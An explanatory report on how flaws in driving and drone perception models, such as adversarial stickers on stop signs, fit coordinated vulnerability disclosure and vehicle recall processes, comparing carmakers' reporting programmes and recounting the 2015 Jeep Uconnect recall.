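# Reporting, fixing and recalling AI flaws in cars and drones

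## How AI flaws in cars and drones differ from other defects

Many cars and drones use machine learning models. Ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer, whereas a trained model learns its behaviour from large collections of examples. These models detect lanes, pedestrians and road signs in camera images, and in some vehicles they also choose the path. They make mistakes, and people can cause some of them deliberately.

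Two established processes deal with flaws in products like cars and drones. Security specialists use coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes later. Vehicle regulators use the safety recall, in which the maker reports a defect to the government, notifies owners and repairs the vehicle free of charge. CVD was developed for programming errors and the recall for faulty parts, but a flaw in a trained model is neither.

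### Where trained models sit in a car or a drone

How much an AI mistake matters depends partly on who is driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts road vehicles into six levels, from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, where the vehicle drives itself on any road at any time. At the lower levels, driver assistance may steer to keep the car in its lane or brake for traffic ahead, but a human driver stays responsible. An automated driving system (ADS), such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving under set conditions, for instance within one city. An attentive driver using assistance has a chance to catch an error, while a robotaxi passenger has almost no chance to do so.

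*Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a report from two EU bodies, describes driving software as a chain of perception, planning and control. Perception uses raw data from cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to work out what is around the car. Planning picks a path, and control converts it into steering, acceleration and braking. Engineers usually split each stage into smaller tasks, such as reading signs or estimating another car's speed, and train a separate model for each.

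Perception relies most heavily on trained models, because nobody has written rules that recognise a pedestrian in every posture and every light. It also comes first in the chain, so the later stages act on its errors. If the perception model misses a stop sign, the planning software doesn't plan a stop and the car doesn't brake, even though every later part has worked as designed. Some developers now train a single network to handle most of the chain, which makes it even harder to tell where an error began.

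Drones use a similar chain with fewer sensors and less onboard computing power. To avoid obstacles, a drone may use a model that estimates the distance to a branch or wall from camera images. To follow a chosen person or vehicle, it uses a model that finds the target in each new image. To land, it may use a model that detects a landing pad or checks that the ground below is clear. Not every drone uses trained models for these jobs. For example, a range sensor and a few written rules can stop a drone short of a wall. The code that keeps a drone level in the air is also usually conventional.

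### Four kinds of flaw

Brake pads get thinner with use until the car takes too long to stop, and a mechanic can measure the pad and replace it. This wear doesn't usually lead to a recall. *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for owners from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists brake pads among the parts that wear out normally and need periodic replacement, and lists steering parts that break suddenly among the safety defects.

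A software vulnerability is an error in code or configuration that lets someone do what the product's security should prevent. Suppose a carmaker's phone app can unlock a car's doors, but the programmer forgot to make the server check that the person asking owns the car. A stranger could then unlock it. Adding the check fixes the flaw, and the stranger's request then fails every time.

In an ordinary driving error by a trained model, a car on an open motorway brakes hard because the model has classified the shadow of a bridge as an obstacle. Nobody intended this, nothing on the car is broken, and the code ran as written. The same car may pass under the same bridge the next day without slowing down.

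The last kind involves an adversarial input, something a person has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it. Dede and colleagues give as examples stickers that prevent a model from recognising a stop sign and paint on the road that misdirects a car. The attacker may not need any access to the car's computers, which is unusual for a security problem. NHTSA's voluntary guidelines, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), list altered road signs and deliberately provoked false detections among the risks for makers to consider.

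The shadow and the stickers may well expose the same weakness in the same model. An engineer could treat them as one problem with one fix, but institutions tend to treat them as two, because accidents go to the people who handle safety and attacks to the people who handle security.

In 2021 Dede and colleagues described the security problems of driving models as largely confined to theory and controlled experiments. They expected that wider use of automation could quickly change this.

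### Why a model flaw is hard to pin down and hard to fix

Unlike the missing check in the phone app, a model flaw has no particular place in the code. What the model has learned is spread over a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and no engineer can read through them and find the one that makes a shadow look solid. Engineers can sometimes trace a mistake to a gap in the training data, such as too few pictures of signs in snow, but only by experiment. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the general point in *Securing AI* that because data shapes these models, their weaknesses are often harder to identify precisely, yet can be easy to exploit.

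When nobody can locate a flaw, it can also be unclear who is responsible for it. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, faced this problem when it published a notice warning that all classifiers trained by gradient descent are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which adjusts a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), whose web edition CERT/CC staff keep revising, explains that the inventors of the method had not put it into any product, and nobody had a list of the companies that had. The problem is smaller with a car because the carmaker is known, though it may have bought the perception model from a supplier.

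A model flaw is also statistical. The model gets most cases right and some wrong, whereas a forgotten check in ordinary code fails every time. If a model misses one stop sign in 100,000 and its fleet passes ten million a day, the fleet misses about 100 a day. Every car running that version has the flaw, but it shows up on so few journeys that most owners never notice it.

That average is a poor guide to how often an attack will succeed, because an attacker chooses the case. Small, well-chosen alterations to an image can change a model's output a great deal, so one altered sign might go unrecognised far more often than one time in 100,000. However, CSET found that attacks on trained models tend to be brittle and fail often, and that demonstrations tend to ignore changing light, noisy data and the other sensors that a real vehicle carries. Its researchers judged such demonstrations more useful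 as warnings than as workable threats. Testers need to run many trials to establish how dangerous a flaw is, because a single attempt, successful or not, is too little evidence.

The side effects of a repair are also harder to predict for an AI flaw. A programmer who adds the ownership check changes one behaviour and can work out fairly well what else the change affects, whereas retraining adjusts numbers that the whole model shares. After extra training on stickered signs, a model might do slightly worse on faded ones or start to report stop signs where there are none, and the only way to find out is to test it again on everything. CSET expects fixes for trained models to be slow, often partial, and either expensive or harmful to performance. It therefore recommends that disclosures stress mitigations, which limit the harm while the flaw remains. For example, a car might compare its camera's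 output with a map of known stop signs.

CSET also expects more of the burden to move from makers to users. This seems right for a company with its own security team, but much less so for a driver, who cannot inspect or retrain anything and can only switch the feature off. CERT/CC caused controversy in 2004 by advising people to use a different browser, and in its guide it asks readers to imagine the same advice today as "drive a different car".

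### How coordinated disclosure works

CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines CVD as gathering information from those who find vulnerabilities, coordinating who shares it with whom, and then disclosing the vulnerabilities and their mitigations, including to the public. The finder, often an independent researcher, usually reports to the maker, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC may mediate.

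The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes the steps in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners. Under this advice, a maker publishes a policy that explains how to report a flaw and promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow it in good faith (safe harbour). When a report arrives, the maker replies within a few days, assesses the severity, develops a fix and lets the researcher check it. The maker then publishes an advisory and a CVE identifier, the public catalogue number for a known vulnerability.

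Until publication, only the people who need the details should have them. According to CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, this embargo normally lasts 45 to 90 days, and both sides should treat the figure as a starting point for negotiation. Under its own *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, however, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the first report whether or not a patch exists, barring special circumstances such as attacks already under way. CISA and its partners add that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because a criminal may find the same flaw independently.

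### How a recall works

In the United States, a recall begins when the manufacturer or NHTSA determines that a vehicle or piece of equipment creates an unreasonable safety risk or fails a minimum standard, according to NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls*. Manufacturers make most of these decisions before the agency gets involved. NHTSA applies the same recall duty whether the problem is mechanical, electrical or software-related.

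Under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), a maker must file a report with the agency within five working days of deciding that a defect exists. The maker must identify the vehicles, describe the defect and its risk, and estimate what percentage of the recalled vehicles have the defect. It must also add a chronology of the events behind the decision and a plan for the repair as the information becomes available. The percentage is informative when only some wheels in a batch are cracked, but it is always 100 when every car in the fleet shares the same flawed model. How often the model errs is more useful, and the maker would have to include that figure in the description of the risk.

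NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2022) gives the maker 60 days from that filing to write to every registered owner, in an envelope marked "SAFETY RECALL NOTICE". If no repair is ready, the maker still sends the letter, then sends a second one when the repair is available. The maker also notifies dealers, within days if the threat is immediate and substantial.

NHTSA's recall system covers motor vehicles and their equipment. US law defines a motor vehicle as one made primarily for public roads, so the system doesn't cover drones.

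### Private reporting and public notice

There are sound reasons why recalls require publicity and CVD delays it. A cracked steering part does not become more likely to break because people have read about it, so the regulator can tell everyone at once without making anyone less safe, and owners who know about the crack will bring the car in. For flaws that someone can exploit, however, CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* warns that disclosure without review and mitigation exposes users to attack, though it accepts that they deserve to know about problems in the products they use.

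The clash is sharpest over the contents of the owner's letter. NHTSA requires the maker to state any conditions that may cause the malfunction, such as freezing weather for a mechanical fault or stickers for a model that they can mislead. It is unclear how much detail the maker would have to give, but a sentence such as "the car may not recognise some altered signs" would warn owners without teaching anyone much about how to mislead the model. The maker must also list any precautions an owner can take. A driver using assistance can watch for stop signs, but it is hard to think of a useful precaution for a robotaxi passenger.

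The two systems are closer on timing than they first appear, because CERT/CC's 45 days run from the first report, while the recall deadlines run only from the maker's decision that a safety defect exists. A maker may study a problem for months before deciding, so owners could in principle hear about a flaw sooner through CVD. Both processes also end with public disclosure. CISA and its partners tell makers to avoid silent fixes, in which a company repairs a flaw without disclosing it. This is a real temptation when the repair can be sent to the car wirelessly.

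In its 2022 guidelines, NHTSA urges makers to set up policies that let researchers report vulnerabilities confidentially, but it also enforces the rules on public notice. The guidelines are voluntary and the filing deadline is law, so once a maker decided that a flaw was a safety defect, it would presumably have to meet the deadline even if it had agreed to an embargo with a researcher.

A researcher who finds that a car drives past a stop sign with stickers on it faces an awkward choice. She can write to the maker's security team and keep quiet while its engineers work on a fix that may be only partial. Or she can file a complaint with NHTSA, which removes the sender's personal details and adds complaints to a public list that it updates weekly. It is unclear which system should handle a model flaw that someone could exploit.

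## How to report a flaw to a carmaker

Many large carmakers now accept reports of security flaws from outsiders. Their programmes are much better suited to ordinary software flaws, such as a phone app that doesn't check who owns the car, than to driving-model errors, such as misreading a stop sign with stickers on it. Of the six programmes compared below, five don't mention driving-model errors, and the sixth excludes all research on driving technology. A researcher can still try to report such an error, but she should read the terms first, because some could prevent her from ever disclosing it.

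### Finding the right recipient

In January 2016 Threatpost could name only two major carmakers with a reporting channel, Tesla and General Motors (GM). GM had some trust to win back. iFixit pointed out that GM had opposed efforts to legalise independent security research under copyright law, and Softpedia's *GM Starts Bug Bounty Program but Would Security Researchers Trust It* reported that GM had taken more than five years to fix an earlier flaw.

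In item G.27 of its voluntary 2022 guidelines, NHTSA asks the whole industry to have a channel for reporting flaws. The agency also points to ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, which requires companies to set up and maintain rules for disclosing flaws. Companies can take the details from ISO 29147, a general standard on disclosure. NHTSA lets each company decide which reports it accepts and how fast it replies.

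The carmaker may not have written the faulty software. In August 2023, Ford announced a flaw in the Wi-Fi software of its SYNC 3 infotainment system. CollisionWeek's *Ford Offers Guidance on Cyber Security Vulnerability on Vehicle Wi-Fi Software* (2023) reports that a researcher found the flaw, but Ford heard about it from the supplier.

The carmaker is the sensible first recipient of a report because it knows which cars contain the software and usually controls the updates. A supplier can correct its software for every carmaker that buys it, which is a good reason to report there first, but an outsider often can't tell who trained a driving model. Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance systems to carmakers, takes reports about its own products, but someone who has watched a car drive past a stop sign without stopping may not know whose system it uses. A researcher can ask the carmaker to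 involve the supplier, though she may not get a say in whether it does. Under Tesla's *Product Security* policy, the company may forward a report to another vendor without discussing it with her further.

She also needs to report to the right branch of the company. Kia America takes reports only about its US products, and Hyundai Motor America's *Vulnerability Disclosure* programme has the same limit. Toyota's North American company refers reports about cars sold by an affiliate to that affiliate, which decides whether to fix the flaw and whether to allow publication. This could complicate reporting a flaw in a model that runs in cars on several continents.

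If the carmaker has no reporting channel or doesn't answer, a coordinator can help, such as CERT/CC or the Automotive Security Research Group (ASRG), which specialises in vehicles. The policy ASRG (2026) introduced on 18 November asks researchers to try the maker first, which its 2025 policy did not. ASRG takes over if the maker is unreachable or stops responding, or if the researcher wants to stay anonymous, needs a CVE identifier or wants an impartial mediator. Its scope covers connected vehicles and embedded systems, which might include a driving model, although ASRG does not mention models.

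HackerOne, which hosts reporting programmes for many companies, also tries to contact companies on a researcher's behalf, but does not guarantee success. The U.S. Department of Transportation's disclosure policy covers the department's websites, including NHTSA's, but not the cars that NHTSA regulates.

### What six programmes accept

The table compares the reporting terms of Tesla, General Motors (as of October 2025), Ford (October 2024), Toyota, the electric carmaker Rivian (November 2026) and the robotaxi company Waymo. Rivian has both a paid bug bounty and a separate policy for reports by email. Toyota's terms come from a copy in the directory FireBounty, so Toyota may have changed them since. The figure for Tesla's top payment comes from an independent directory's entry, *Tesla*.

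| Company | Channel | Scope | Payment | Publication | Legal promise | Model behaviour or sensor manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Email for vehicle flaws, Bugcrowd for rewards | Security mechanisms of infotainment, gateway, Tesla-developed control units and energy products | Up to $100,000 | After a reasonable time for a fix | No legal action if the researcher follows the rules; extra promises for pre-approved researchers | Unmentioned |
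| General Motors | HackerOne | GM products and services, with exclusions | None mentioned | After GM confirms the fix | No civil action | Unmentioned |
| Ford | HackerOne | Mostly web and app flaws in its examples, with some rules for vehicle research | None mentioned | With Ford's approval | No legal action | Unmentioned |
| Toyota | HackerOne | Named websites; Toyota and Lexus vehicles | None mentioned | On request; HackerOne's guidelines apply to vehicle flaws | No legal action over in-scope reports | Unmentioned |
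| Rivian | Intigriti for the bounty, email for other reports | Bounty: websites and apps. Email: products too | $100 to $5,000 under the bounty | Bounty: with written consent. Email: after the fix | No action under hacking or copyright law | Unmentioned |
| Waymo | Google and Alphabet's reward programme | Some online services; vehicles and driving technology excluded | Under Google's rules | Under Google's rules | None on its research page for work on vehicles | Out of scope |

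Waymo's reward programme excludes cybersecurity research on its vehicles and on the Waymo Driver, its automated driving system. The company also warns riders that tampering with security controls may lead to legal action. It has good reason to be cautious, since members of the public don't own these cars and an experiment on one could endanger passengers and people nearby. But flaws in a robotaxi's model matter most because there is no driver to catch its mistakes, and the programme wouldn't cover such a flaw even if a researcher noticed it from the pavement.

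Rivian's bug bounty doesn't cover its vehicles, even though the company lists remote control of a vehicle among the scenarios that worry it most. The bounty pays up to $3,500 for finding a way into the website. Researchers who find a flaw in the car have to report it under Rivian's email policy, which offers no reward.

Tesla's policy covers more of the car. The driver-assistance computer would presumably count as a control unit that Tesla developed. But the policy limits research to security mechanisms, and the way a model classifies a stop sign is hardly a security mechanism.

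The other three programmes leave more room for argument. GM excludes speculative reports about theoretical damage without concrete evidence, and Toyota excludes flaws that are hard to exploit. Either company could use its rule to reject an attack that works only in good light at low speed, but would find it harder to reject a well-documented failure that happens nearly every time. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* define a vulnerability as a software bug that lets an attacker break an expressed security policy. They add that design flaws may qualify, so a sympathetic reader at the company could accept a report of a model flaw.

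NHTSA tells carmakers to consider the risk of altered road signs, yet none of these six companies invites reports about them. Before submitting anything, a researcher would do well to ask whether the company accepts reports about errors in its driving model. She can ask this without revealing how to cause such an error. Woven by Toyota, Toyota's software subsidiary, invites researchers to ask first about flaws outside its stated scope.

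### What the law protects

In the United States, a researcher who looks for flaws in cars could face a company lawsuit and criminal charges under either of two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted software, including the software in a car.

Researchers have some protection against both. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks for three years at a time, and in October 2024 renewed the exemption for good-faith security research until October 2027. It covers work on lawfully acquired devices, such as the researcher's own car, if she takes care to avoid harm. Under a Justice Department policy from May 2022, federal prosecutors should not bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't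 bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing, and the department can change it without Congress's approval.

The companies' own promises give researchers some further legal protection. GM treats research that follows its policy as authorised under the hacking law and promises not to bring a copyright claim. If someone else sues, GM will confirm on request that the researcher followed the policy. Tesla makes similar promises about both laws, but only to researchers it has approved in advance. Its promise under the hacking law covers only work on a registered car or one of its energy products. A researcher who registers a car also keeps its warranty, except for damage from her own changes, and Tesla will make reasonable efforts to restore software she breaks. Ford cautions that it cannot speak for law enforcement or other copyright owners.

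Research on a driving model may not fall under either law. If the researcher drives her own car past her own sign on private land, she hasn't broken a digital lock or entered anyone else's computer. She probably needs the exemption if she copies the model out of the car to study it. Both the exemption and the charging policy protect research into security flaws, but it is unclear whether a misread sign counts as one. Neither protects her if she alters a real sign on a public road, which is a crime in many places and could kill someone.

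### Writing the report

Woven by Toyota asks reporters for the product and version, the flaw's nature and impact, how someone could exploit it, steps to reproduce it, the date it was discovered and their contact details. Most companies ask for roughly the same information. Toyota requires a proof of concept (a working demonstration) for every vehicle report, and GM recommends screenshots or video. Ford also considers how much effort an attack takes and how likely someone else is to discover the flaw.

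One successful request to unlock a stranger's car (with the stranger's permission) is enough to prove a flaw in the phone app, but one video of a car driving past an altered sign is much weaker evidence, because the model might have missed that sign without the alteration. The researcher should repeat the test with both altered and clean signs. If the car missed the altered sign 18 times out of 20 and the clean one once out of 20, the company could see that the alteration caused most of the misses. The company would also need the speed, the light and weather, and the exact software version, since an update may have changed the model. If the car missed the sign but braked for another reason, such as a map that showed the junction, the researcher should report that too.

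These tests need a closed site. Tesla forbids researchers to compromise a vehicle's safety or expose others to danger, and Ford bars any modification to a car used on public roads that could affect the safety of people in or around it.

The finished report could help an attacker, so the researcher should send it through the company's secure channel. Tesla provides an encryption key for this. She should also check what rights she gives up by submitting it. Anyone who submits a report to Ford agrees not to sue the company over the report's contents or how Ford uses it. GM and Rivian take the right to use a submission for any purpose. These terms let a company build a fix without negotiating over who owns the idea, but Ford's seem broader than a repair requires.

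### How many reports come in

The person who reads the report will probably have many others to handle. Pwn2Own Automotive, an annual contest, pays researchers to demonstrate previously unknown flaws in car technology, and the organisers pass these on to the makers. Researchers demonstrated 49 such flaws in 2024 and another 49 in 2025, according to *From Bug Bounty to Battlefield* by VicOne, the security company that co-hosts the contest. In January 2026 they demonstrated 76, and the winners shared $1,047,000 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*).

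The contest provides little evidence about driving models. VicOne's *Tesla and alpitronic Named Title Sponsors for Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* lists its six categories: Tesla, infotainment systems, two classes of charger, charging software and operating systems. On the last day, contestants attacked infotainment units and chargers, often through conventional memory errors. Organisers decide what to pay for, so the total partly reflects their choices.

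Catalogues of reported flaws have a similar bias. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg reviewed 413 automotive vulnerabilities reported between 2022 and September 2024 and found that they increasingly concerned apps and online services around the car, according to Nordqvist's *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* (2026). The security company PCA Cyber Security counted 265 automotive vulnerabilities in the first three months of 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier, in figures that longform.social published. The two counts may use different definitions, so comparing them doesn't measure growth. The teams that sort, or triage, these reports evidently deal with a lot of web and app security and may have nobody who can judge a claim about a perception model.

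AI tools could make the queue longer, because they help people find real flaws and also produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. The best evidence of strain comes from outside the car industry. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that on 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, and has promised an update in early 2027.

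The evidence from carmakers is more limited. By November 2026, Rivian's bounty had received 589 reports and accepted 92, fewer than one in six. Over the previous 90 days, a first response took just under two weeks on average, and a decision took more than three weeks. The programme seems busy, but Rivian doesn't publish how many of its reports came from AI tools, and duplicates and out-of-scope reports filled these queues long before AI did. Japanese carmakers have warned that AI could help hackers find flaws in cars, according to AutoPro's Vietnamese report *AI ngày càng giỏi, ô tô càng dễ bị hack* (2026), but their concern is more about attackers than about handling incoming reports.

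GM and Ford already reject the raw output of automated scanners. Stricter screening would save their staff time, but it could exclude an unusual report from a stranger who claims a car misreads signs. Clear test results give such a report a better chance of getting through.

### Agreeing a date

The researcher should settle when she can publish before she sends the details, because submitting a report often means accepting the company's terms. Ford aims to reply and complete triage within two working days but sets no target for the repair. Daimler Truck says a vehicle flaw takes significantly longer to fix than one in an ordinary IT system, because the software has to meet strict safety and regulatory requirements. That is a fair argument for a longer embargo, but not for an indefinite one.

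Under GM's terms, researchers must wait to publish until GM confirms that it has completed the repair, and they may not publish at all if there is no completion date. *Additional Rules and Out of Scope*, from the parts supplier Marelli, contains almost the same clause. This works for a flaw such as a missing check in a phone app, because the check is either in place or not. Retraining a model may only make it miss altered signs less often, so it is hard to say when that repair is complete.

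Other companies are stricter still. Mobileye "does not allow public disclosure of any identified vulnerabilities", and Lucid Motors, an electric carmaker, had a similar ban in its programme on Bugcrowd in 2024. Toyota and Woven by Toyota don't let a researcher tell third parties that she has reported anything without permission, unless one of their limited exceptions applies. Read literally, this clause would stop her from filing a complaint with NHTSA, because a regulator is a third party. A court might not enforce it that far, but few researchers would want to risk a lawsuit.

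HackerOne's standards set default rules, which a company's policy can override. Under these defaults, the researcher or the company can ask to publish the report once the company has resolved the flaw, and it becomes public within 30 days if nobody objects. If a company ignores a formal request for 180 days despite regular reminders, the researcher may publish unless the company's policy forbids it. A company can also switch disclosure off, in which case researchers can't publish even the reports it has rejected.

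A company could decide that a model flaw, such as misreading a stop sign, isn't a vulnerability, close the report as out of scope and still require the researcher to keep the flaw secret. The researcher might also lose legal protection. Toyota's promise not to sue, for example, covers only in-scope reports.

A researcher who can't accept such terms can ask the company to agree to a date in writing. She can also write to it outside its programme, which leaves her freer to publish, but she may lose its promise not to sue. If the maker doesn't respond, she can go through ASRG, which normally publishes 90 days after it receives a report. ASRG expects the maker to acknowledge the report within five working days. If it hears nothing, it sends a reminder on day 30, tries other people at the company on day 40 and starts preparing for publication on day 50. ASRG's schedule gives a carmaker more time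 for a difficult repair than CERT/CC's standard 45 days, but the carmaker still can't prevent publication just by not replying.

### Who else hears about the flaw

Under items G.28 to G.33 of NHTSA's guidelines, a carmaker should have a written plan for responding to incidents, with clear roles and outside contacts, and should measure how well the plan works. Its staff should document every reported vulnerability and the reasoning behind how they handled it. They should also plan how to deal with new flaws in cars on the road, cars at dealers or in storage, and future models. NHTSA adds that even when a flaw is too minor for an immediate fix, a known remedy should go into a later software release.

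Good records would matter if NHTSA later asked when a company first knew about a problem. For a driving model, they would ideally include the test results and the model version, so that engineers could repeat the test after retraining.

NHTSA also wants companies to report incidents to CISA, and to share incidents and vulnerabilities with the Automotive Information Sharing and Analysis Center (Auto-ISAC). The industry set up Auto-ISAC in late 2015, a few months after researchers' remote takeover of a Jeep led to a recall, and it had 64 member organisations in early 2022. Members can warn each other about a flaw in a shared component before it becomes public. If several carmakers bought the same perception model, Auto-ISAC could be the fastest way to reach them all.

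However, NHTSA is not a member of Auto-ISAC and has no access to the information that members share there. Companies may speak more freely without their regulator present, which helps to get flaws fixed. But dozens of companies could know about a weakness in a driving model while the agency responsible for recalls does not, at least until one of the makers decides it is a safety defect.

### Checking the fix and publishing

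Checking a fix can be simple. In June 2019 a security researcher reported to Tesla a flaw that exposed information about vehicles. Curry recounts in *Cracking my windshield and earning $10,000 on the Tesla Bug Bounty Program* that Tesla issued a fix the same day and the attack stopped working. Tesla paid the reward three weeks later. Owners didn't have to install anything because the flaw was on Tesla's side, not in the cars' software.

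Some companies ask the person who reported a flaw to check the fix. Rivian may pay up to $50 for this, which is reasonable for repeating a web request but wouldn't cover a day at a test track. To check a retrained model that reads road signs, a researcher would have to install the new version and repeat all her test runs, both with and without her stickers on the signs. Even if the model passed, she would know only that it handles those stickers. If the company changed something other than the model, such as how the car combines its camera with its map, it should tell her so she can test that instead.

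Once both sides are satisfied, the maker publishes an advisory, ideally on the same day that the researcher publishes her account. ASRG can assign a CVE identifier, unless the maker normally issues its own, and will credit the researcher if she wishes. The account should name the affected versions, describe the conditions under which the car failed and explain what drivers can do. If the flaw is in the model, she has good reason to leave out the exact pattern on the sign, at least at first, because a partial fix may not stop every variation of it.

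Cars also don't all get a fix on the day it is released. Daimler Truck points out that it can't force owners to install an update, because the vehicles belong to them. Before publishing the details, the researcher should ask how many cars are running the new version.

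## Vehicle hacking disclosures and the 2015 Jeep recall

In July 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles because an attacker could use the mobile phone network to interfere with their controls. It was the first recall over cybersecurity, and public filings document almost every step. The flaw was an ordinary software vulnerability, not an error in a trained model. Engineers knew where it was and could correct it and test the correction. Even so, 18 months passed between the flaw's discovery and the first repair for owners, and a year after the recall about one in five of the vehicles still didn't have the new software.

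### Eighteen months before the recall

The weak point was the radio, a touchscreen unit called Uconnect that was made by the supplier Harman and also handled navigation and phone calls. It accepted commands from outside the car without checking who had sent them, and an intruder could use it to reach the vehicle's controls. FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American company, wrote in a chronology for NHTSA that an outside security tester found the problem in January 2014.

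Harman began work on a fix straight away. In July 2014 the factories started building 2015 models with the main weaknesses fixed, and they added protection against short-range attacks in January and July 2015. Owners of 2013 and 2014 models got no fixes until 16 July 2015, when the company released all the improvements as a single update. Changing the production line first makes sense because every unrepaired new car adds to the problem, but it left existing customers with less protection than buyers of new cars for about a year.

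Two independent researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, also found that they could gain access to the system. According to ICS-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, an advisory from a US government security team, they coordinated with FCA US for nearly nine months before going public. They therefore first contacted the company in about October 2014, some nine months after it had learned of a weakness. Under its standard 45-day disclosure policy, CERT/CC would have published before the end of the year.

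### From a free update to a recall

On 14 July 2015 an internal committee at FCA US approved a free update for owners, with letters and emails to explain it. The company treated the update as an extended warranty programme, not a recall. It told NHTSA about the plan in a call on 15 July and released the update on 16 July. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2015), the company contacted the agency after Miller and Valasek said they would present the flaw at the Black Hat security conference in August.

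NHTSA received the researchers' own report on 20 July, according to its *ODI Resume* (2015). The next day, Wired described how they had disabled a Jeep's transmission while one of its reporters was driving the car on a highway near St. Louis. The CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) lists other effects that Wired described. At low speed the pair could stop the engine, brake abruptly or disable the brakes, but they could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. A researcher who repeated the demonstration on a public road today would break the safety rules of Tesla's and Ford's reporting programmes.

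FCA US had taken a year and a half to offer owners an update. NHTSA asked the company for a safety recall on the day the article appeared, and two days later, on 23 July, the company turned the offer into recall 15V-461.

Carrier Management (2015) reported that the recall also covered about a million more vehicles than the company had first identified as needing the update. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) lists a total of 1,416,903 vehicles.

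That count missed some cars. On 3 August the company confirmed that certain Jeep Renegades had the same radio, and on 11 August it filed a second recall, 15V-508. In its chronology for that recall, FCA US (2015) acknowledged that it hadn't known in July that these cars had the flaw. The public learned of them in early September from a Reuters report that Fortune published as *Fiat Chrysler to recall 7,810 SUVs over hacking concerns* (2015). FCA US had chosen the radios and sold the cars, yet it overlooked several thousand of them. An outsider would find it much harder to work out which cars share a driving model.

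### A recall without an admitted defect

The committee at FCA US met again on 23 July and decided that the flaw was not a defect under the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, but it approved a recall "in cooperation with NHTSA and as an abundance of caution". In the recall report, the company used slightly softer wording, saying it had not determined that a defect existed.

This wording may have helped the company, because the five-day reporting deadline starts only when a maker decides that a defect exists. If FCA US had called the flaw a defect in July 2015, NHTSA could have asked why the company hadn't reached the same conclusion in January 2014. The company maintained that it had told the agency "in a reasonable and timely manner". It also had good reason to avoid a dispute, because it was days away from accepting a $105 million penalty over its handling of other recalls. The U.S. Department of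 Transportation announced that, under that settlement, an independent monitor would track the company's recall performance.

FCA US said it knew of no complaints, crashes or injuries, and of no intrusion outside research, although many of the vehicles had been on the road for up to three years. That record would be strong evidence that a cracked steering part posed little danger, but it is much weaker evidence for a flaw that someone can exploit, because the danger then depends on whether anyone has worked out how to exploit it, and two researchers had just done so.

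The company argued more convincingly that the mobile network had already blocked distant attackers. It estimated that an attacker would now have to be within about 30 metres, and that only the 3% or so of owners who subscribed to the car's Wi-Fi hotspot were still at risk. That is a large reduction, although 3% of the recalled vehicles is still about 42,500.

In the recall report, FCA US estimated that 1% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, which is hard to explain because it was recalling all of them over the security of the same radio software. The company denied there was any defect, so perhaps it gave a figure only to complete the form.

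Security specialists rated the flaw as severe. ICS-CERT scored it 8.3 out of 10 and CERT/CC scored it 8.5, while *Harman-Kardon UConnect Vulnerability* (2015), the researchers' own advisory from IOActive, rates it critical. These ratings describe how much an attacker could do and how easily. They don't settle whether the risk to safety is unreasonable, which is the legal question in the US, because that also depends on how likely an attack is. ICS-CERT itself thought a working attack would be difficult to build.

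Mark Rosekind, who led NHTSA at the time, said the recall "sets an important precedent". It did so in practice, because a carmaker had recalled vehicles over a security flaw before anyone was hurt. But the recall settled little legally, since FCA US conceded nothing and NHTSA never had to prove its case. The agency set out its legal view in a 2016 bulletin.

### Why the network block came first

The vulnerable radios connected through Sprint, a mobile network operator. A remote attacker also had to use Sprint's network, so Sprint could stop the dangerous traffic before it reached any car. It tested a block in one market on 22 July and extended it nationwide on 23 July. Owners didn't have to do anything and lost no services. The block also protected the Jeep Renegades, which FCA US did not yet know were vulnerable.

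The software update had to be installed in each car separately. Owners could download it to a USB drive and install it themselves, or have a dealer do it for free. As part of the recall, FCA US also posted USB drives to owners, with notices going out between 25 August and 28 September. However, ICS-CERT warned drivers in its advisory on the flaw not to plug in USB drives of unknown origin, so careful owners might have thrown away a drive that arrived unexpectedly in the post.

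The block only mitigated the flaw, and ICS-CERT noted that the radio's software remained vulnerable until someone updated it. When NHTSA acknowledged the second recall, it cautioned that the block might not cover every vehicle and that it did not address other routes of attack. A further measure on 27 July also blocked the short-range attacks.

The block took only two days after the Wired article, which raises the question of why nobody had put it in place in early 2014. A company spokesman said that until July 2015 FCA US had not known exactly what method the researchers used. But it had known for 18 months that the radio accepted commands from strangers, which seems reason enough to have asked Sprint for help. The block might not have worked at the first attempt, since General Motors tried something similar with its own network operator in 2011 and failed.

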